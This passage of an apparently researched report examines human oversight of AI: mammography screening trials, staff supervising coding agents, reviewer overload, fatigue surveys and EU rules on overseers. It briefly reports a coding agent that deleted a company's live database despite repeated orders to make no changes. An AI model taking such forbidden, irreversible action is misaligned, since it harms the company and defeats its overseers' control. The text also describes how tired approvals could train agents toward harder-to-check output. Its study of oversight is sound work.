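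Experience gave more protection against AI errors in two other experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 percent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable with or without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that misleading output nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of more advanced trainees stayed about the same. These results support MASAI's rule that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

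In MASAI's design, a mammogram with a wrongly low risk score gets one reader instead of two, and that reader sees a score indicating that cancer is unlikely. At scores of 1 to 7, the reader also gets no marks. The radiologist's mistakes are then no longer independent of the software's, which is the kind of shared failure Sagan warned about at nuclear sites. A wrongly high score is less likely to cause a missed cancer, because two people check the mammogram. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled only 39 percent of those in the highest-risk 1 percent, so they were clearly willing to overrule a high score. It is harder to tell whether they would resist a falsely reassuring one equally well.

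Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to have some influence on radiologists, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women when the risk was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. The interval cancers suggest that this did no harm overall. But Lång and colleagues also warned that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much over time. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection improved later in the trial partly because radiologists had learned to trust the software, and after some years that trust could turn into complacency.

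Programmes that adopt the method could watch for this by giving some low-score mammograms a second reader. But if it takes about 9,000 such readings to find one missed cancer, they would learn very slowly. They might learn faster by slipping in old mammograms with known cancers and low scores, as airports do with fake weapons.

### AI as the second reader

In another design, one radiologist reads every mammogram and AI replaces the other. Warren and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, tested Google's software on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They combined its decisions with those the original first reader had made without AI. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then settled the cases that needed discussion, a step called arbitration.

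| | AI chooses one reader or two (MASAI) | AI replaces the second reader (Warren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by people | 44% fewer | 46% fewer |
| Cases for discussion | 3% more | 53% more |
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more | No significant difference |

The studies used different software and different women, so the last row does not show that MASAI's design is better at finding cancer. The difference in discussions is more informative. The number of discussions more than doubled at the London centre that discussed only disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found a similar pattern, with 46 percent fewer initial readings, 60 percent more arbitration readings and 32 percent less reader time overall.

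This design requires extra discussions, but a person whom the AI has not influenced assesses every mammogram, so a false low score cannot reassure that reader. The design has also worked in routine screening. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, describes a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues of more than 58,000 mammograms, in which one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250.

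However, people have to accept the software's findings when they are correct. Before arbitration, the radiologist or the AI had flagged 32 percent of the interval cancers in the London study, compared with 15 percent for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9 and 6 percent. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They often had good reason, because the software had not marked the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had located it, but in another 24 it had marked only the cancer.

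The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 48 percent of the cases they discussed. Replacing the second reader with AI would spare radiologists many quick, mostly normal readings, but they would spend more of their remaining time arbitrating cases in which they often think the AI is wrong.

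## Office and software workers who supervise AI agents

Office workers who use AI agents often create their own list of work, whereas the radiologists in MASAI worked through one that somebody else had prepared. A software engineer might start one agent on a bug, another on a new feature and a third on the user manual, then answer the agents' questions, read what they produce and decide what to keep. The engineer remains accountable for the result, including code they did not write and may not have read.

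Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, spend an average of 20 hours a week in it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time without human intervention, although by January 2026 one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If an engineer needed 15 seconds to deal with the result of each 45-second stretch, the fan-out formula for drones would give a limit of four agents, and supervising them would take all of the engineer's time. When agents work for longer stretches, they interrupt the engineer less often but leave more to read at the end of each one.

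### Agents waiting for people

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's staff, who use agents unusually heavily. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. But in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, titled after one employee's description of the job, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that an agent was waiting for a person to respond for about 80 percent of the time in these sessions.

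An agent also waits while its overseer is at lunch, in a meeting or unaware that it has stopped, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that employees were busy all that time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A robotaxi that waits for an answer may block a road, whereas an idle agent usually delays only its own task. Employers therefore have more freedom than Waymo had in San Francisco to let requests wait until somebody has time to read them properly.

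Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote in a week. The last column below adds how much of that text a person could read in ten hours.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
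| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

The engineers could not read all of the agents' output even if they spent all 168 hours of the week reading. They may not need to, since some of it is probably abandoned attempts and routine progress notes. But checking a contract or a program takes longer than reading it at ordinary speed. The quality of the engineers' oversight depends largely on how well they choose what to read.

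The agents give workers little help with this choice. One engineer complained that agents report small and serious problems with the same urgency. The submarine technician whose alerts mixed intrusions with printer notices had the same difficulty.

Some employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. One set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests, and some have one agent review another's work. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent, and was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29 percent. These figures do not measure how much of their working day employees spent managing agents.

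The median time employees spend in meetings also rose by 20 percent in a year, partly because the company had grown. Among technical staff who manage nobody, it rose by 16 percent. Wilmers and colleagues remark that when employees take a break from managing agents, they typically join a meeting. A meeting may relieve the monotony of reading but, like the data entry in Warm's experiment, may give little rest.

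### From writing to checking

Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations in New Zealand to describe how AI moves work to the people who check its output. An employee who is good at prompting AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject. An expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. Tate and Yang estimate that the reviewer's share of the work has risen from about 20 percent to more than 80 percent.

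They did not measure those shares, but AI could overload the reviewer while saving the company time. Suppose, for example, that a company produces 20 reports a week.

| Hours of work | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting each report | 8 | 0.5 |
| Checking each report | 2 | 4 |
| Drafting all 20 | 160 | 10 |
| Checking all 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 90 |

The company needs less than half the hours it did before, but the expert who used to check every report in a 40-hour week now has two weeks' work to do in one. The writers have 150 spare hours, enough to generate another 300 drafts. The company could use some of that time to train writers as reviewers, but if it dismisses them instead, the expert gets no help.

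Tate and Yang report that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes let work through. They also heard of burnout and high turnover among experts. When an expert leaves, a more junior colleague who is more willing to trust the AI may take over. This is a serious risk if office work resembles radiology, where wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced readers of medical images most.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, workers spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-written texts that a few heavy users sent to colleagues. One IT team received seven pages of instructions. The sender may spend seconds on such a message, while the recipient needs more than ten minutes to understand it. At another company, the chief investment officer found that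 an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions.

More output can also mean more faults to correct, even if its quality stays the same. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study of Anthropic's staff, reports that code written by agents was deleted and reversed at the same rates as code written by people. But each engineer was submitting about five times as many changes as in December 2025. If the reversal rate stayed constant, an engineer who used to have two changes reversed would now have about ten. The rate includes only faults that somebody noticed, and engineers who can read only 2 percent of their agents' output may overlook many.

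### A workday with fewer pauses

*AI Is Increasing Workload, Not Reducing It*, a Harvard Business Review article by Ranganathan and Ye (2026), reports how this kind of work developed at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The University of California, Berkeley researchers studied the company from April to December 2025. They watched people at work two days a week, followed internal messages and carried out more than 40 long interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

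Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers, for example, began writing code. Engineers then had to review that code, coach the colleagues who wrote it and finish their incomplete work. Much of this help happened in chat messages or brief conversations at someone's desk, so a manager who looked only at assigned tasks would have missed it.

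Employees also sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and just before leaving their desks, so that the AI could work while they were away. Each prompt took little effort, but some people later realised their breaks no longer refreshed them. This would matter if office workers benefit from short gaps as watchers did in Jenkins's 1958 experiment. People who ran several agents at once had to keep switching their attention and checking results.

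In an interview with Counts for Berkeley's business school, Ye said that people described excitement and momentum while using AI, but sometimes felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. A questionnaire that asked only about the last task could therefore miss the strain. Ye and Ranganathan also found that faster work gradually raised expectations of speed. According to Karasek's theory, people who choose their own tasks should feel less strain, but these employees had less choice once their colleagues had got used to the new pace, and the engineers had never chosen the extra reviewing.

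The study describes one company closely and has no comparison group. Ranganathan and Ye called it research in progress. They warned that overwork could lead to more errors but did not report any error counts. Their observations are still useful evidence of how the workload moved between colleagues, which a survey of individual workers would hardly show.

### The "brain fry" survey

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) looked for similar strain in a much larger group, surveying 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, also in Harvard Business Review). Supervising AI was the most tiring way of using it. The table gives the main comparisons, all based on workers' own ratings.

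| Workers who reported | Difference from workers who did not |
|---|---|
| That their AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| That their employer expected more work from them because of AI | 12% more mental fatigue |
| That their manager left them to work out AI alone | 5% more mental fatigue |
| That their manager made time for questions about AI | 15% less mental fatigue |
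| That their employer valued work–life balance | 28% less mental fatigue |
| That AI did much of their routine work | 15% less burnout |

The last row is about burnout; fatigue was no lower among those workers. Bedard and colleagues explain that AI can relieve people of tedious work, which is emotionally draining, but supervising AI uses up attention and working memory. An employer who surveys staff only about burnout could therefore miss the fatigue. AI use in general did not predict more burnout, although it did in Liu and colleagues' survey of Chinese radiologists.

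Bedard and colleagues asked survey respondents whether they had ever felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their cognitive capacity, which the researchers call "AI brain fry". Of those who used AI at work, 14 percent said yes. They described a mental fog or buzzing, headaches and slower decisions, and several had to leave their computers to recover. The share ranged from 6 percent in legal jobs to 26 percent in marketing. The amount people have to read probably doesn't fully explain this difference, because at Anthropic the legal staff's agents produced about twice as much text as the marketing staff's. But the Anthropic staff and the survey respondents worked for different employers, and some job groups in the survey were probably small, since its 1,488 respondents were spread over many kinds of job.

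Workers who had experienced brain fry reported 33 percent more decision fatigue than those who had not. They also scored 11 percent higher on a measure of how often they made minor errors and 39 percent higher on one for major errors, such as those affecting safety or important decisions. Thirty-four percent of them intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25 percent of the others.

These answers do not show that tired overseers miss more of an AI's errors. People can report only the errors they know about, and they may never learn of the ones they missed. Anyone who answers yes to the brain fry question is also blaming AI, which people might do if they were exhausted for other reasons or wanted to explain a serious mistake. Asking whether something "ever" happened also doesn't show whether it happened once or every day.

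### Shared processes and the limit of three tools

In the survey, mental fatigue was significantly lower where teams had built AI into their common processes. It was higher where people felt pressure from their team to use AI, or where some members used it much more than others. Bedard and colleagues give no figures for these differences. A shared process might help because colleagues know who checks what and hand over work in a form the next person expects. Uneven use could add to fatigue if a few enthusiasts produce text that everyone else has to read, like the senders of "Claude grenades".

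But the survey was done at one point in time, so it cannot show that shared processes caused the lower fatigue. Well-organised teams may also have more reasonable deadlines, and teams with simple work may find AI easier to integrate. The largest difference in the table is in work–life balance, which has no special connection with AI. Good employers may protect their staff from fatigue, or contented people may answer every question more favourably.

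People in the survey also said they felt more productive using two AI tools at once than one, and slightly more productive again with three. Beyond three, their ratings fell. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, wrote that productivity "plummeted", but Bedard and colleagues describe only a dip, and nobody measured actual output.

Bedard and colleagues then treat this as a limit of about three agents, which does not follow because the question was about tools. An engineer might run ten agents with one tool, while someone else might use four tools, one each for search, translation, drafting and images. A company that needs a cap on agents would have to find it by testing how well its own staff check the agents' output.

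BCG also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) notes that the researchers included academics from the University of California, Riverside, as well as BCG staff. Bedard, a BCG partner, told Rogelberg that companies should redesign roles instead of adding AI to existing duties. This advice is sensible, but the survey did not test it, and companies hire BCG to do this sort of work.

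### How much time checking takes

For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who did most of their work on computers. AI users said they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the work needed to make AI usable.

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
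| Checking its output | 2.2 |
| Working out what went wrong and fixing it | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

Workers spent only 2.2 of the 6.4 hours checking, or 3.9 if correction counts as oversight. Correcting was the most exhausting part. More than three-quarters of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, and Hinds and colleagues note that the coworkers who have to correct such work often did not produce it and lack the background to fix it.

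People who said AI had improved both the amount and the quality of their work spent 40 percent of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33 percent among those who had benefited least. This may be because careful checking improves results, or because people who care about quality check more and also judge their work more favourably. In either case, an employer who cut botsitting hours to save money could lose the checks that make the output usable.

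The survey relies on respondents' memories, and technology workers, senior staff and AI users made up a larger share of respondents than of the general workforce. Several of the researchers work at universities, but the survey comes from an institute run by Glean, which sells AI software for workplaces. Hinds and colleagues found that workers whose AI systems had better access to company information were 64 percent less likely to feel worn out by AI. Glean profits if employers act on that result, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

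### Approving work without reading it

The Glean survey also gives indirect evidence of approval fatigue. Forty-one percent of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain if asked. Workers who used AI for more of their working time were more likely to say so.

| Share of work time involving AI | Deliver work they could not explain | Use output they know is flawed |
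|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19% | 24% | 6% |
| 20 to 49% | 43% | 12% |
| 50% or more | 54% | 16% |

Hinds and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, the 69 percent of AI users who admitted to at least one of several lapses. But those lapses include using tools their employer had not approved and blaming AI for their own mistakes, neither of which necessarily involves careless checking. The two columns above measure careless checking more directly, though a person can read something carefully and still be unable to explain it.

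Among workers who felt worn out by AI, 95 percent admitted to at least one lapse, compared with 55 percent of the others. Hinds and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which checking tires people, tired people check less, and their colleagues then have more to clean up. The survey cannot establish that order of events, because someone who has fallen behind for another reason might both feel worn out and skip the checks.

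Software companies could look for approval fatigue more directly by recording how people respond when a coding agent asks permission to act, but the approval rate alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and two of them are harmful. A careful engineer who refuses only those two approves 99 percent, and a manager could easily overlook the difference between that and the 100 percent of an engineer who clicks "yes" every time.

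Recording how long people spend on each request would help identify those who answer too quickly to have read it. It would miss those who look at a request without taking it in, as the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot may have done. The best test would be to insert harmless imitations of bad requests and count how many of them people refuse, much as airports test screeners with fake weapons. Researchers could then compare refusal rates between the first and sixth hours of a shift, or between people supervising one agent and people supervising five.

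Like remote agents for robotaxis, workers who wait for an AI agent's approval requests cannot stop a mistake it makes without asking, however attentive they are. Hinds and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database, although the company's founder had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Preventing the deletion would have required a technical block.

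### What employers have tried

Huxiu reports that AI now drafts some of the documents that junior lawyers used to learn on, so some law firms have junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together to develop the juniors' judgement. This probably does little to relieve the seniors, who still have to read each draft and now also explain their corrections.

Joint review could eventually give companies more people who can check agents' work, which matters because some companies are hiring fewer beginners. At Anthropic, the share of junior staff among new technical employees fell from 27 to 9 percent. If other companies do the same without another way to train reviewers, their existing experts will face a growing load with nobody to succeed them. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about operators whose skills had come from running plants by hand.

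It is uncertain whether joint review catches more errors, since interviews cannot measure that. A junior who hears the senior's opinion first may simply agree with it. The experiments on blinded checks suggest that the junior should read the draft alone and note any problems before the two compare their findings. This would also show the senior what the junior missed.

Requiring more people to approve an AI's work can fail completely if the checking isn't divided among them. In 2025, lawyers for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Walmart filed a motion that cited eight cases invented by an AI tool. One lawyer had used the tool, and the rest of the team approved the motion. Hinds and colleagues suppose that each lawyer assumed somebody else had checked the citations, which would be a clear example of social loafing. Assigning one named person to look up every case would have taken less work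 than having the whole team skim the motion, and would have made clear who was responsible.

At the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, engineers became reviewers informally, because colleagues kept bringing them code. This shifted the strain to the engineers without giving them time for the reviews. A company could make the arrangement fairer by appointing reviewers, reducing their other duties and limiting how many drafts they receive. In the earlier 20-report example, an expert with 40 hours a week could check only ten AI-generated reports. Limiting the expert to ten a week would prevent overload, but limiting how many agents each writer runs would not, because one writer could generate ten drafts in five hours.

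Anthropic's staff have tried giving some of the checking to other agents. An agent that sorts requests by urgency could spare its overseer many interruptions, and one that reviews code might find faults that no person has time to look for. But agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their checks are not independent. The overseer also has to decide how far to trust the reviewing agent, and may become complacent after a long run of good results. When a team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website began using AI for the writing, the company moved its members to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Good tests can reduce how much people have to read later, but the team had to learn a different job.

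Ranganathan and Ye propose changing when people deal with AI, rather than who does so. Teams would hold back results that are not urgent and deliver them in batches, set aside periods without interruptions, and pause before important decisions to consider a counterargument. Batching would make agents wait longer, which is acceptable if the delay does little harm. It would give people longer stretches to read carefully, but could also leave them with a larger pile at the end of the day, when they are most tired. Ranganathan and Ye report no trial of these suggestions.

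A team could also put agents' requests in a shared queue, so that any colleague who is free can answer them. This suits Waymo because its requests are short and need little background. An engineer who takes over someone else's agent halfway through a long task must first learn what the task is for and what the agent has already tried. A queue would therefore work best for small, self-contained checks, such as whether a citation exists or a program passes its tests. Larger tasks would probably have to stay with whoever started them.

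Sharing this work requires colleagues to know who has time, and people have reasons to hide it. One executive in Anthropic's interviews found that employees would not admit how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the extra ten hours a week walking their dogs. In Glean's survey, 32 percent of workers hid their use of AI, and Hinds and colleagues explain that people who finish early have learned to expect more work. Huxiu's account offers some support for this. Where the interviews identified a clear benefit from AI, it was higher output in 55 percent of cases and more rest for employees in only 1 percent. Some managers also used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to ask staff immediately why they had slowed down. Workers in these conditions have little reason to offer to check a colleague's drafts when they have time.

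## Legal duties and proposals for staffing AI oversight

Engineers who end up reviewing their colleagues' AI-written code often have no formal role as reviewers and too little time for the work. European law is beginning to require some employers to formally appoint overseers and equip them for the job. The rules mostly cover who may oversee a system, with almost nothing on how much one person can oversee.

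### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems serve purposes listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants, grading exams or recognising faces at a distance. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Software that picks out mammograms for a second reader would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not.

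The company that develops a high-risk system has to make oversight possible. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, it must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults;
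- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

The clause on automation bias requires only that developers enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and a warning in the manual might be enough. Awareness probably helps a bit, as training about typical errors did in Skitka's flight simulation.

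Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not define support. A court could take it to include enough time for each case or a colleague to consult, but an employer could argue that a telephone helpline is enough.

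Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the developer has specified. They can therefore decide how many overseers to hire, how long they watch and how many cases they receive, within the limits of other laws, such as those on working hours. But deployers must also follow the developer's instructions for use. If those instructions limited each reviewer to 40 cases an hour, a deployer would find the limit hard to ignore. Developers have little commercial reason to write such a limit, because it would make their product more expensive to run.

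*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an account by Sterz and colleagues in which effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can reduce, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 26 covers power and knowledge by requiring authority, competence and training. It covers exhaustion and motivation only if the "support" it also requires is read to include them.

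### Two people for a biometric match

The Act requires a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so much of the rule's value will depend on how often governments use the exception.

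Both verifiers must agree before the deployer acts on an identification, whereas in breast screening either radiologist can flag a possible cancer. Requiring agreement makes wrong identifications rarer but also causes the deployer to reject more correct ones. In the invented example below, each verifier accepts 10 percent of false matches and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. The last column uses the earlier formula for two people whose errors are correlated.

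| | One verifier | Two, with independent errors | Two, with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches accepted | 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| Correct matches rejected | 10% | 19% | 16.3% |

The benefit of a second verifier depends on how independent the two checks are. The Act requires the verifiers to work "separately" but does not specify whether the second may see the first one's conclusion, and the experiments on blinded checks suggest that hiding it would be safer. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both verifiers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, who may already expect a match after following a suspect on camera.

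The rule sets a minimum number of people for each decision but doesn't limit how many decisions each person can make, so the same two employees could confirm 500 matches in a shift.

### What applies in December 2026

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. According to its preamble, delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

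| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Already applies |
| Articles 14 and 26, for systems with a listed purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Full compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The AI literacy duty, which already applies, became weaker in July. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course on automation bias would probably satisfy the duty, even if the people who took it then had 15 seconds to review each case.

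Private companies can also keep older systems outside the rules, because the high-risk requirements will cover a system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs recruitment software in November 2027 and never substantially alters it may never have to appoint an overseer under Article 26. This exemption probably matters most for simpler scoring tools, since AI products that change often are likely to lose it.

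The Commission must still publish guidelines on how to apply both articles. The guidelines could explain what support an overseer needs, including time and relief, without another change to the Act.

### A duty to provide enough staff

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, deals with staffing more directly. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and taxi services, and use software to assign jobs, set pay or suspend accounts. The platform's staff oversee this software, and a mistake can harm its couriers and drivers.

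Platforms must provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. They must evaluate these effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If an evaluation finds that decisions have violated someone's rights, the platform must stop it happening again, if necessary by changing the software or switching it off. Overseers need the competence, training and authority to do their job, including authority to override the software.

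The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection. The directive's protection could ease the strain of being responsible for a system that the employer would prefer not to interfere with, since an overseer who blocks many suspensions costs the platform money. It is less clear whether the directive would protect overseers who refuse to decide more cases because they lack time to read them.

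Under the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Suppose a platform's software recommends 600 suspensions a day. Deciding them takes 100 hours of work at ten minutes each, or five hours at 30 seconds each. If employees work eight-hour shifts and are busy 70 percent of the time, the platform needs 18 people in the first case and one in the second. The directive does not specify how many are enough. Workers are entitled to written reasons for a suspension, which may discourage 30-second decisions, although software could draft the reasons too.

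A directive binds private companies mainly through the national laws that implement it, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. About half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, put the final number at four. The fourth was probably Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in the keywords of Haász's (2026) *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

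Germany was among the countries furthest behind. A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) reported in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, had recently called on the government to present a draft. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until governments act, most platforms in the EU have no enforceable duty under the directive to employ enough overseers.

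### No limit on workload

Neither law sets a maximum number of cases per hour, systems per overseer or minutes of continuous watching, or a minimum break. European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous watching, but the evidence for that limit proved weak. California's lawmakers dropped fixed ratios for robotaxis. Setting one number for every high-risk system would be even worse, because a recruitment tool and a medical scanner have little in common.

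Without a numerical staffing rule, an inspector has to judge whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes this requirement as difficult to check with traditional compliance tests. It notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement. An inspector can ask for a training certificate or check that a stop button works, but neither would show whether an overseer in the sixth hour of a shift is still reading the screen. Regulators could instead let employers choose their own staffing and require them to show that it works by reporting how busy their overseers are and how many known errors those overseers catch.

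### An inventory of remedies

The most detailed set of proposals for AI agents comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who listed measures for developers and for the organisations that use agents. For employers, they include:

- **Breaks:** the employer enforces them, so that people cannot keep going until their attention fails.
- **Rotation:** people move between tasks, or do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without.
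- **Shifts:** several people share long or high-stakes oversight, so that each can rest.
- **Separate roles:** the person who approves an agent's work does not benefit from the approval.
- **Aligned incentives:** the employer drops targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those for volume of output, and rewards good oversight.
- **Planted errors:** the employer inserts known mistakes into the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them.

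Unlike ordinary rotation, alternating between assisted and unassisted work maintains the skill an overseer needs to judge the agent, a skill Bainbridge feared operators would lose. But it may not be restful, since drafting a contract alone can be harder than checking one. In the baggage experiments, breaks eased distress without improving detection, so an employer should not assume that rotation will do both.

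If the person who approves an AI system's action does not benefit from it, they have no personal gain to tempt them into approving it. However, an independent overseer needs extra reading time to learn what the work is for. Separate approval is therefore easiest to justify for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments or deletions, where that time is small compared with the possible damage.

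Output targets may matter more than any schedule. If a company judges engineers by how many changes they complete, careful reading lowers their count, and a mandatory break leaves them less time to meet the target.

Developers can also help by designing agents that could work within fixed limits and ask for approval only outside them, present related actions together for review, or have software check whatever does not require judgement. Mitchell and colleagues also want more friction. For example, an interface might make overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask what evidence would change their mind. This friction protects independent judgement but makes each case take longer, so an employer who adds it without reducing the number of cases will increase the strain.

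Bad oversight could also make the agent worse. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. A tired overseer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and training on those approvals may lead the agent to produce more of these summaries, which are harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but do not show it happening in a particular product. If they are right, a tired overseer at one company could contribute to poorer oversight at others that use the same model.

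### Planted errors and surveillance

Employers could also record how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. But approvals may get faster because the reviewer has become more skilled, and disagreements may become less frequent because the agent has improved. Employers can help rule out these explanations by planting errors, which a skilled reviewer should still catch.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become unreliable once people are rewarded for them. For example, staff rewarded for long reviews can leave a window open while they do something else, and staff rewarded for disagreeing can reject good work. Mitchell and colleagues do not settle how best to use these methods.

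Their suggestion that a missed error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining offers a partial answer. Small samples are unreliable. An overseer who normally catches nine in ten planted errors will still miss three or more in a set of ten about 7 percent of the time, by chance. Such a false alarm is tolerable if it leads to an unnecessary break, but not if it leads to a formal warning. Before the work reached a customer, employers would also have to remove every planted error the overseer missed, which is harder with a contract than with an X-ray image of a bag.

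The European Union's directive on platform work bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban covers couriers and drivers but not the office staff who oversee the software, who have to rely on general privacy and employment law.

### Work that people want to do well

Monitoring can show that an overseer has lost interest, but it cannot make the job interesting. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each person received two exercises with 41 answers each, along with a model solution and the points the AI had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

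Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier using what they had learned about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly, or making sure that borderline cases were fair. Some preferred the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Enjoyment is a poor guide to where the errors are, so if an employer let overseers choose their own cases, they might be happier but the grading might be less accurate.

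In the discussions that followed, participants wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for, understand how the AI decides, contribute meaningfully to the result, and have contact with other overseers as well as with the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a general theory of good work, in which jobs should be stimulating, allow people to develop mastery, give them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. From this they derived 12 recommendations for designing oversight software.

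A workshop with twelve people can show what makes oversight unpleasant, but not which design catches the most errors or how the job feels after a year. The participants' wish for contact with colleagues fits the robot-search experiments, in which pairs who shared robots and could talk reported less effort and frustration. An employer who gives each overseer a private list of cases may therefore remove one of the few things that make the work bearable.

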